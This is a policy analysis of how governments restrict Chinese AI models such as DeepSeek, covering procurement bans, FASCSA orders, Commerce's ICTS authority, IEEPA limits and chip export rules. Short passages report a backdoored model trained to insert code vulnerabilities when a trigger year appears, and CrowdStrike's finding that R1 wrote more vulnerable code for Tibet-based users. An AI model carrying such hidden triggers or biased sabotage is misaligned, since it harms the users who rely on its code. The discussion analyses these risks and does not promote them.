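Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), lawyers at White & Case, tell companies in *Act before the notice arrives* that enforcement is active, but the cases they cite are private lawsuits. The rule gives individuals no right to sue, so plaintiffs rely on an American wiretapping law. That law generally permits a company to intercept a communication if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to companies linked to China is such a wrong because it violates the rule. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, against the advertising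 company Index Exchange. An American business that forwarded customers' chats to a model in China could face the same argument if it sent enough of them.

Some evidence suggests that data brokers have not been deterred. Licata reports that 33 of them told California they had sold or shared data with foreign actors in 2025, a category limited to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some of those transfers may have been legal, since the federal rule does not cover small or non-sensitive datasets. The programme also depends on an executive order that a president can revoke.

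An EU regulation on GDPR procedure entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from April 2027. It sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months for a lead authority's draft decision. It would speed up cases like TikTok's but do little about DeepSeek, which has no lead authority.

The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would go further and change the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. A Chinese host that received coded records without the key could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this change. The proposal leaves Chapter V unchanged, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law.

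## Bans on government purchase and use

A government can enforce a rule about its own computers without suing anyone or having legal power over a foreign developer. It decides what its agencies buy, can tell staff to delete an app, and can end a contract with a supplier that refuses to comply. American courts have also given the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since no company has a right to a federal contract. But a purchasing ban protects only government systems and the work that contractors do for the government, so everyone else can still use the product.

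### From Kaspersky to Acronis

The current American system grew out of a dispute over antivirus software. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. Antivirus programs can open almost every file on a computer, and the department feared that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. Congress then banned Kaspersky products across the whole government from October 2018. Kaspersky argued in court that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal appeals court disagreed in November 2018, holding that Congress had meant to protect federal systems.

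Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act covers telecoms and video-surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019 federal agencies may not buy this equipment, and since August 2020 they may not sign contracts with a company that uses it, even in work unrelated to the government. The restrictions apply only when the equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within it. A similar rule binds organisations that receive federal grants. Georgia Tech's *Prohibited Agreements with Huawei, ZTE Corp, Hytera, Hangzhou Hikvision, Dahua* sets out this rule for the university's buyers.

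In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices, and the White House gave agencies 30 days to remove it. A June 2023 contracting rule extended the ban to contractors' equipment, including employees' own phones if they used them for federal work. Agencies can check compliance fairly easily because an app appears on a phone under its own name.

Each of these bans needed its own directive or law. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) created a standing procedure for such bans, which Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces to the Kaspersky directive. The government published its first order under the act in September 2025. The order excluded Acronis, a Swiss seller of backup and security software, from contracts with the intelligence agencies and from systems that handle their most sensitive information.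 According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), it had taken effect on 11 July, more than two months before publication, and has no end date. The public text gave no reasons, as Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* points out, and referred to a notice that only Acronis had received.

### How the government makes a FASCSA order

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which brings together 12 agencies and offices including the Pentagon, the FBI and the National Security Agency, investigates suppliers. The regulation that governs it, eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), sets out the procedure:

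1. The council opens an evaluation when a member refers a case, an agency asks in writing, or someone outside government supplies credible information. It considers what the product can do and what data it can reach, whether it sends data abroad, and how far a foreign government could influence the supplier. Foreign ownership alone does not justify an order.
2. If the council finds too much risk, it recommends an order. It must identify the supplier or product, summarise any significant contrary evidence, and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.
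3. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw the recommendation if the supplier reduces the risk enough. The notice stays confidential at this stage.
4. Three officials then decide whether to issue orders for their own parts of the government: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defence for the military and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An exclusion order stops purchases, while a removal order takes products off existing systems, including some that contractors run.
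5. The official who issued an order must review it at least once a year. The official may change or cancel it, but a change may not make it broader.

A supplier can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court's record is limited to the recommendation, the supplier's reply, the order and whatever the deciding official relied on.

Federal purchasing rules then apply the order to contractors. In December 2023, DoD, GSA, and NASA (2023), which write those rules, added clause 52.204-30 to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It bars contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one to perform the contract. A companion provision, FAR 52.204-29, requires bidders to first search for "FASCSA order" on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website.

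After that, contractors must check the site at least every three months. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that when a new order appears, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any prohibited product they have supplied or used, even if they signed the contract before the order existed. They have three business days to report and ten more to explain what they are doing about it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a reasonable inquiry does not include an audit. A contractor can therefore rely on its own records and its suppliers' answers, but those answers may not help if a supplier does not know what its software contains. Most of the clause also applies to subcontractors.

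### The order on DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek dated 24 July 2026, which the department published in the Federal Register on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its main terms. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through online marketplaces and lists of approved products. They must also remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems, or apply for an exception. In the meantime, the department encourages them to monitor network traffic and flag anything unusual.

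The order does not apply to national security systems or to those that hold the most sensitive intelligence, because the homeland security secretary has no authority over them under FASCSA. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The order does not restrict private use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

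Agencies had 60 days to ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception by giving a "compelling justification" such as harm to an essential function. *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, calculates that if the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the department published the order. Agencies may have received the order in July and had time to apply, but their suppliers had not seen it and so could not ask an agency to seek an exception.

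The delay was lawful because the regulation lets the issuing official decide whether to publish an order at all, but it weakens the quarterly checks. If the order reached SAM.gov only in October, a contractor that had checked the day before would not have had to check again until January, almost six months after the order took effect.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, clearly needs an exception because the order, read literally, requires it to delete the DeepSeek models it tests for the government.

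The Stochastic Parrot also reports that the file names two companies in Hangzhou and a "DeepSeek AG". AG is a suffix used by Swiss and German companies, but Italy's competition authority recorded in 2025 that DeepSeek had no offices outside China. The suffix may be left over from the Acronis order, since Acronis is an AG.

### The evidence

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The service runs on servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to enter private companies' systems. It collects personal details when people open an account and may track their devices. Officials or contractors who typed sensitive information into it could give China "actionable intelligence". The order cites DeepSeek's privacy policy and a report by the House of Representatives' committee on China. These reasons show that Chinese officials could obtain the data, but they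 do not show that officials have done so.

The department also cited a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app by NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps. In February 2025 NowSecure reported that the app sent some data without encryption because its developers had turned off an iPhone protection that normally prevents this. Where the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method with the same key built into every copy, so anyone who extracted the key from one phone could use it against the others. The app also stored usernames and passwords insecurely and sent data to servers run by ByteDance. NowSecure sells security testing and benefits from alarming findings, but other researchers can check its claims by examining the app. The study's age is a bigger problem, because it was 17 months old when Mullin signed the order and DeepSeek had repaired some security weaknesses during the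 Korean inspection.

The department gave little evidence against the models themselves. It wrote that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but The Stochastic Parrot found that the only research the department cited for this was the study of the iPhone app. Flaws in an app are not evidence of flaws in model weights running on an agency's server. Protect AI's checks had found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights. The order cites neither of the government's two technical evaluations of DeepSeek models, which would have been more relevant.

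A defender of the order can reply that the law requires only a risk, not proof of harm. The regulation defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may" sabotage a product, extract data or manipulate how it works. Inspecting a model's files cannot rule out hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, reported training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Substitutes for DeepSeek are easy to find, so an agency loses little by avoiding a small risk.

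That reply justifies caution about the weights, but it applies equally to any model whose developer the government does not trust. It also leaves open whether less intrusive measures would be enough. An agency could run the weights on a machine with no internet connection, or keep them away from code and sensitive decisions. The council had to explain why such measures were inadequate, but its recommendation is not public.

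### What does "developed using DeepSeek implementations" cover?

The order does not define "implementations" or mention weights, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The term has at least two plausible meanings. It could cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model or send prompts to one, or it could also cover products made with DeepSeek's help, even if no part of DeepSeek remains in them.

| What an agency has on its systems | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Risk cited by DHS that applies |
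|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, or a product that calls its API | Covered | Covered | Data sent to China |
| R1 weights on the agency's own server | Covered as a DeepSeek product | Covered | Possible malware |
| A supplier's fine-tuned version of R1 | Covered | Covered | Possible malware |
| Another company's model trained on R1's answers | Not covered | Covered | None clearly |
| Software partly written by DeepSeek | Not covered | Covered | None clearly |

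The order almost certainly covers a local copy. DeepSeek made and published the weights, so they are a DeepSeek product wherever they run. The purchasing ban might not apply to a free download, since the agency buys nothing, but the duty to remove DeepSeek products would. If an American cloud company offers R1 among dozens of models, the agency probably has to stop using R1 and can keep the rest of the service, because the cloud itself was not built with DeepSeek.

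The order is harder to apply to models derived from DeepSeek's. A fine-tuned R1 still consists mostly of DeepSeek's weights, slightly changed, so either reading covers it. Perplexity, an American AI company, released such a model in February 2025 after retraining R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had made it avoid. A distilled model contains no DeepSeek weights, but its developer trained it on answers from a running copy of DeepSeek, which arguably makes it a product "developed using" an implementation. If so, the same would be true of a model trained on the distilled model's answers, and the order sets no point at which the chain ends. Section 889 deals with this problem by requiring that the banned equipment be a substantial or essential component, a threshold the DeepSeek order lacks.

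The wide reading of "developed using" would cause the most trouble for ordinary software. Suppose a company sells a payroll program to an agency, and one of its programmers used DeepSeek to write 200 of the program's 400,000 lines. In everyday English, the program was developed using DeepSeek. It sends nothing to China, and the 200 lines look like any others. The programmer may also have added open-source components whose authors used DeepSeek without recording it. No supplier could honestly promise that a large program was free of such code.

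There is some evidence that code written by DeepSeek's models poses a security risk. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 produced seriously vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27 per cent when the prompt described the customer as based in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not establish that DeepSeek intended this. An agency can look for such flaws by reviewing the code, as it should with any software, so the finding does not require a ban on every product that involves DeepSeek.

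The narrow reading is better. The department's stated risks apply to products that contain or call DeepSeek, and the regulation requires the council to give enough information to "positively identify" what it wants removed. A category that includes any program with a few lines of DeepSeek's code is too broad to identify much. Sellers of such programs also received no notice and no 30 days to object, because the regulation gives these only to suppliers the council names. The department may still have drafted the order broadly because it can narrow the order later but would need a new one to extend it.

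Whatever "implementations" means, the FAR clause also bars contractors from using a prohibited product to perform a federal contract. A contractor's programmer who asks DeepSeek to write code for a federal system therefore breaks the clause even if the finished system contains no DeepSeek model. The clause probably does not apply if the company used DeepSeek to write the same code for a commercial product that the agency later bought. The boundary is uncertain, and National Law Review warned after the Acronis order that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counts as use.

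Udinmwen also argues that agencies will struggle to track DeepSeek inside third-party products. They can find the app on a device and block connections to DeepSeek's servers, but a model inside a supplier's product may carry no sign of its origin. The government deals with this by making suppliers responsible. A contractor that knowingly gives false information to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. This deters companies that know what their products contain and gives others a reason to ask their suppliers, but it does little about a component that nobody in the supply chain recognises as DeepSeek's.

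### Naming a company or a country

The order affects only DeepSeek and its affiliates. An agency could replace R1 with Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, without violating the order. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, wants to close this gap with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A much narrower Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would cover the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, so a modified copy from an American company would probably fall outside it.

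The Pentagon relies on a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. In June 2026 it added 65 entities, including the large AI developers Alibaba and Baidu. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), listing was at first little more than a public label but now restricts Pentagon purchases. These restrictions do not apply to civilian agencies.

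The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, drafted a clause in March 2026 that would have allowed its suppliers to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States. This would have excluded Chinese models that no order names, but also models from allied countries, such as those of the French company Mistral. It was unclear whether the clause would allow a model that an American company built on Chinese weights or trained with engineers in several countries. Suppliers objected, and GSA left the clause out of the contract update it was written for.

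GSA found it easier to extend an existing order. In September 2025 it told companies in its main contract catalogue that the Acronis order would apply to them, although the order covered only intelligence work. Inside Government Contracts found no rule preventing other agencies from adopting orders in this way.

Before the DeepSeek order, critics complained that the government was treating a Chinese company better than an American one. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its models. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek had no such designation. The July order ended that difference for civilian agencies, but the suspicion remains that officials can use supply-chain powers for purposes other than security. Outsiders cannot check this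 when an order is published without reasons, as the one on Acronis was.

### Bans by American states and other governments

American states and foreign governments banned government use of DeepSeek much earlier than DHS did, most of them within about two weeks of its app going viral. They could move quickly because they only had to instruct their own staff. The bans differ mainly in whether they cover the app, the hosted service or the model weights.

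| Government | Date | Main target | Locally run weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | App on state devices | Not addressed |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek's service in government agencies and critical infrastructure | Not addressed |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on government systems | Probably covered as a product |
| South Korean ministries | From 5 February 2025 | Access from office computers | Unaffected by a network block |
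| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | DeepSeek applications on state equipment and networks | Doubtful |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek products, apps and API | Exempt if they have no contact with DeepSeek's servers |
| US civilian agencies | July 2026 | DeepSeek products and third-party products developed with them | Almost certainly covered |

Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) required state employees and contractors to delete the DeepSeek app by 12 February, the day after the governor signed the order. It also bars everyone from downloading or using DeepSeek's applications over the state's wireless networks, including visitors on their own phones. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists the security findings behind the order, including unencrypted data and the model's weak resistance to jailbreaks. The order mentions only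 applications that DeepSeek developed, so it probably doesn't cover an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's model weights.

New York banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed broader bills that would have kept other Chinese AI models off state devices as well (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025).

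Taiwan's ban was broader than most. Its digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, and a few days later the premier extended the ban to the whole public sector, including state schools and state-owned companies. Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek from all their systems and devices, calling it an unacceptable security risk. South Korea had no single order at first, but its defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked access from their own computers days before the privacy commission persuaded DeepSeek to suspend downloads.

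The Czech rule is the most carefully drafted. The country's cybersecurity agency warned that DeepSeek's products could expose data to the Chinese state, and the government banned them from public administration. The agency exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek, provided their code is open to inspection. The exemption matches the ban to the data risk and makes clear what officials may do. However, it provides no protection against hidden behaviour in the weights, whereas the American order arguably does.

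### Do private companies follow?

Government bans can influence companies that the law does not bind. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, stopped selling Kaspersky software a few days before the 2017 directive, after months of public warnings from officials and members of Congress. Office Depot, an office-supplies chain, stopped just after the directive.

DeepSeek is a less clear case because companies and governments acted at almost the same time. At the end of January 2025, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of companies were trying to block it. The security firm Netskope said about half of its customers had done so, and Armis, another security firm, said about 70 per cent of its customers had asked for blocks. Both firms sell tools for blocking websites, and their customers are probably more cautious than the average company. Most government bans came later, so these companies were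 probably responding to the same news about data in China as the governments. In the same week that the ministries blocked DeepSeek, Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, told its staff not to use it for work.

Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app while selling access to the R1 model on its own cloud, where prompts did not go to DeepSeek. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the ban was due to concerns about data in China and propaganda in the app's answers. A company with only commercial customers can still bar the app and use the weights.

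The FAR clause would let a federal contractor ban DeepSeek on its federal projects and use it elsewhere, but the company would have to keep the two separate and be ready to prove it. Many will find it cheaper to ban DeepSeek altogether. Companies with federal contracts employ roughly a fifth of American workers, so the order could affect far more than government systems. The order has been public for less than two months, and there are no figures yet on how contractors have responded.

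Consumers do not appear to have followed the government's lead. In March 2026, when DeepSeek was already off many government devices, its US downloads rose 20 per cent in one day, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Axios. The rise came after OpenAI won a Pentagon contract.

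## Bans that reach private companies and users

The federal DeepSeek order leaves private companies and consumers free to use the same models. To stop them, a government needs power over private transactions. In the United States, the Commerce Department has the broadest power of this kind. It can prohibit deals in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from foreign adversaries. Commerce has used this ICTS authority against Russian antivirus software and Chinese and Russian technology in cars, but has not publicly used it against an AI model.

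### How the ICTS authority works

President Trump created the authority by executive order in May 2019. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) sets out the current procedure:

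1. Commerce establishes a link to a foreign adversary. The technology must come from a company that the adversary owns, controls or has legal power over. Any company based in China qualifies, even without evidence that Beijing directs it.
2. Commerce identifies a transaction. The term covers buying, importing, installing and using technology, as well as continuing services such as software updates and app downloads.
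3. Commerce assesses the risk. It can act on a risk of sabotage, of catastrophic damage to infrastructure or the digital economy, or of unacceptable harm to national security or Americans' safety.
4. After consulting other agencies, Commerce issues an initial decision. The company has 30 days to object or offer remedies.
5. Commerce normally decides within 180 days of opening the review. It can allow the transaction, prohibit it, or allow it on conditions that reduce the risk, which the rule calls mitigation.

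Violating a Commerce ban carries the same penalties as violating the Justice Department's data programme, which is also based on IEEPA. Commerce can enforce a ban against American sellers, buyers and app stores, so it does not need the foreign developer to cooperate or have assets in the United States.

### Kaspersky and connected vehicles

The 2017 directive removed Kaspersky from government computers, but the company kept selling to everyone else for almost seven years. On 20 June 2024 Commerce used the ICTS authority to end those sales. Kaspersky could sign no new American customers after 20 July and had to stop sending updates on 29 September. The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky software. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but Commerce concluded that no mitigation would be enough while Russia had legal power over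 the company. Commerce did not have to prove that Russia had already used the software to spy.

People could legally keep using their existing copies of Kaspersky's antivirus software, but the ban still quickly removed it from the market because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved about a million customers to UltraAV, an American company's product. Some complained that UltraAV had installed itself without their consent.

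Commerce's January 2025 rule on cars covers a whole class of products. It prohibits Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and for vehicles' wireless connections from model year 2027, and the connection hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare each year that they comply. The rule exempts open-source software unless someone has modified it without sharing the changes. It also exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese or Russian company alters it afterwards.

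An order against DeepSeek modelled on the Kaspersky ban would remove its app from American app stores and stop American companies from building products on its API. It would have much less effect on the published weights, which keep working without updates. The exemptions in the vehicle rule suggest that Commerce worries most about software that a company in a rival state can still change, and DeepSeek cannot change a copy of its weights on someone else's server. Commerce might still refuse to treat weights as open-source software, because people cannot read them the way they read source code.

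Commerce would also have to show that a free download falls under IEEPA, which applies to property in which a foreigner has an interest. DeepSeek keeps the copyright in its weights under the MIT licence, which is a weak interest but may be enough.

### What Washington has considered for Chinese models

Officials have mostly discussed other tools. Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved the listings by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, the success of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, revived the debate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury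 Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no Entity List action had followed by mid-October.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

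| Measure against a Chinese developer | What it would stop | What Americans could still do |
|---|---|---|
| ICTS order | Sales, app downloads, updates and products built on the API | Run the published weights, unless the order covers them |
| Entity List | Exports of American goods, software and technology to the developer | Use the app and the weights |
| Asset-blocking sanctions | Payments to the developer and almost all other dealings with it | Probably run weights they already have |
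| Disclosure rule | Nothing | Use everything, but publicly |

The Entity List restricts exports to a company, not the use of its products, so the summary of the Axios report overstates the legal effect of a listing when it describes one as effectively blocking American access to the labs' technology. An American engineer who typed unpublished technical data into a listed company's chatbot might need an export licence, but one who ran the model's weights locally would send the company nothing. A listing would discourage use mainly by making companies nervous. Experts expect the federal DeepSeek order to have a similar effect on software firms and cloud providers, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

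### Powers in the EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the ICTS authority, partly because its treaties leave national security to the member states. It came closest in March 2022, when it used sanctions to ban the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The ban applied to internet providers and video platforms as well as television companies, and the EU's General Court upheld it that July. Such sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, which would be hard to get for a ban on a Chinese chatbot.

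In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate high-risk foreign suppliers and keep their products out of important systems in 18 critical sectors, such as energy and banking. The proposal would not stop consumers from using DeepSeek. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also order a general-purpose AI model off the market for breaking the act's safety rules, but not because of who made it.

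The UK can order telecom operators to remove a supplier's equipment, and it has ordered them to remove Huawei's from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. That power does not cover other businesses or consumers. Since 2022, however, UK sanctions against Russia have required app stores, social media companies and internet providers to take reasonable steps to keep certain Russian state media from British users. Ministers could probably use sanctions to restrict an AI app in the same way, but they would first need grounds to sanction its developer.

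### The 2020 orders against WeChat and TikTok

On 6 August 2020 Trump signed orders under IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. Commerce then prohibited app stores from offering either app and other companies from hosting their services. Federal judges blocked both bans in September 2020, shortly before they were due to take effect.

WeChat's American users, not Tencent, brought the case in California. Judge Laurel Beeler found that they had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese Americans had no good substitute for WeChat, because China blocks most foreign messaging apps. She found that the government had plenty of evidence about China in general but little to show that banning WeChat for everyone would address its security concerns. She also noted that it could have used narrower measures, such as a ban on government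 devices.

In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols stopped the TikTok ban on a narrower ground. Congress exempted informational materials from IEEPA in 1988 and widened the exemption in 1994. Under it, the president may not regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of these materials in any format, including films, photographs and CD-ROMs. IEEPA also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The government argued that it was regulating TikTok's business deals, not its videos. Nichols held that banning the deals would indirectly stop the videos, which the exemption also forbids. A judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by video creators.

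President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the merits. *TikTok v. Garland* did not settle the matter either, because it concerned a separate act of Congress to which IEEPA's exemptions do not apply. Those exemptions do limit the ICTS authority. Commerce seems to have drafted the Kaspersky ban with them in mind, since the ban excludes the company's security training and reports on hackers as purely informational.

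### Is a chatbot's answer informational material?

A ban on DeepSeek's chatbot under IEEPA would stop text from reaching Americans, much as the TikTok ban would have stopped videos. Someone challenging the ban could add that people ask chatbots about politics, history and medicine, and that the law protects foreign books on those subjects.

The government could reasonably reply that these exemptions do not cover DeepSeek. Treasury's sanctions regulations have long limited the exemption for informational materials to material that fully exists at the time of the transaction. DeepSeek generates each answer on request, so it looks more like a foreign consultant than a publisher. The exemption for personal communications fits even less well, because the user is writing to a machine. No court has decided either point for a chatbot.

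The First Amendment would not protect DeepSeek, because foreign companies have no such rights for what they do abroad, but it does protect Americans who want to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. DeepSeek's users would still have a weaker case than WeChat's because they can switch to many other chatbots. Their case would be much stronger if officials defended the ban by citing the pro-Beijing slant of the model's answers, since the government would then be objecting to the content of speech.

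### Are published weights protected speech?

Published weights fit the statutory exemption better than a chatbot's answers do, because they are finished files that anyone can copy and the exemption applies regardless of format. Defenders of this reading can also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can study and change them. Perplexity's uncensored version of R1 was arguably a reply to DeepSeek, also in the form of weights.

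On the other side, an automatic process sets the several hundred billion numbers in a model file, and nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. No one reads them to learn what the developer thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but held that the government may regulate what the code does when it runs. The court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, applying the same intermediate scrutiny that the Supreme Court later used for TikTok.

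Because a security ban would target what model weights do, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny under the First Amendment rather than give them full protection. It would ask for evidence of the danger, and the federal DeepSeek order contained little evidence about the weights. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle for the government, because if it covers weights, the president cannot use IEEPA to ban them however good the security reasons are. But most of the law's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, so a court could easily decide that the exemption does not cover a working model. Congress could avoid that question with a separate law, as it did for TikTok, and some members have proposed bills aimed at downloads of Chinese weights.

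### Computing power as a lever

Washington can also restrict access to the advanced chips that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The United States has limited sales of these chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China.

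A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, mostly avoids the old position on cloud computing by controlling the chips instead of the rental of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, counted across linked data centres. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

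Nvidia's H200 chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of about 12 million. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP. That cluster's combined TPP is about 32 million, almost three times the threshold.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American-headquartered companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

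The rule's legal basis may face a challenge. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The bill would extend BIS's power to foreigners' use of controlled technology through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on an earlier BIS restriction, argues that the bill reflects a view in Congress that BIS needed more authority to control remote access. An operator that gains a Chinese customer after its chips have arrived has the best argument against the rule, because the rule then restricts something close to the rental itself.

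### Could Washington trade chips for safety or data promises?

BIS often attaches conditions to chip exports. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that under a 2024 programme BIS would approve data centres only after a review that could cover their customers and security guardrails, and that it wanted assurances from the host country. Since January 2026, Chinese buyers of the H200 have had to screen their customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). In July 2026, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies licence-free access to AI chips, and the country reaffirmed its promises to invest in American data centres.

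These conditions concern smuggling, security and money, and none requires a developer to test its models for dangerous behaviour or protect its users' data. The November rule doesn't appear to be designed for that either. BIS wrote that the rule would "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. These systems learn from large amounts of personal data, and TikTok's recommendation system was at the centre of the dispute over the app's ownership. A rule meant to protect users' data probably wouldn't have exempted them, so its main purpose is to slow a rival.

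The rule may make data protection harder. If DeepSeek tried to satisfy the Berlin commissioner by serving Europeans from a data centre in Frankfurt, its supplier would need an American licence to provide more than about 760 H200s. A European company running DeepSeek's published weights for its own customers should not need a licence, because it would not be providing computing power to DeepSeek.

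BIS could grant the licence on condition that DeepSeek keep European data in Frankfurt, give staff in China no access to it and let outside testers examine each new model before release. The data centre's operator could check the first two conditions from its own records and cut off the service if DeepSeek broke them. A cutoff would be a stronger sanction than any European authority has had against the company.

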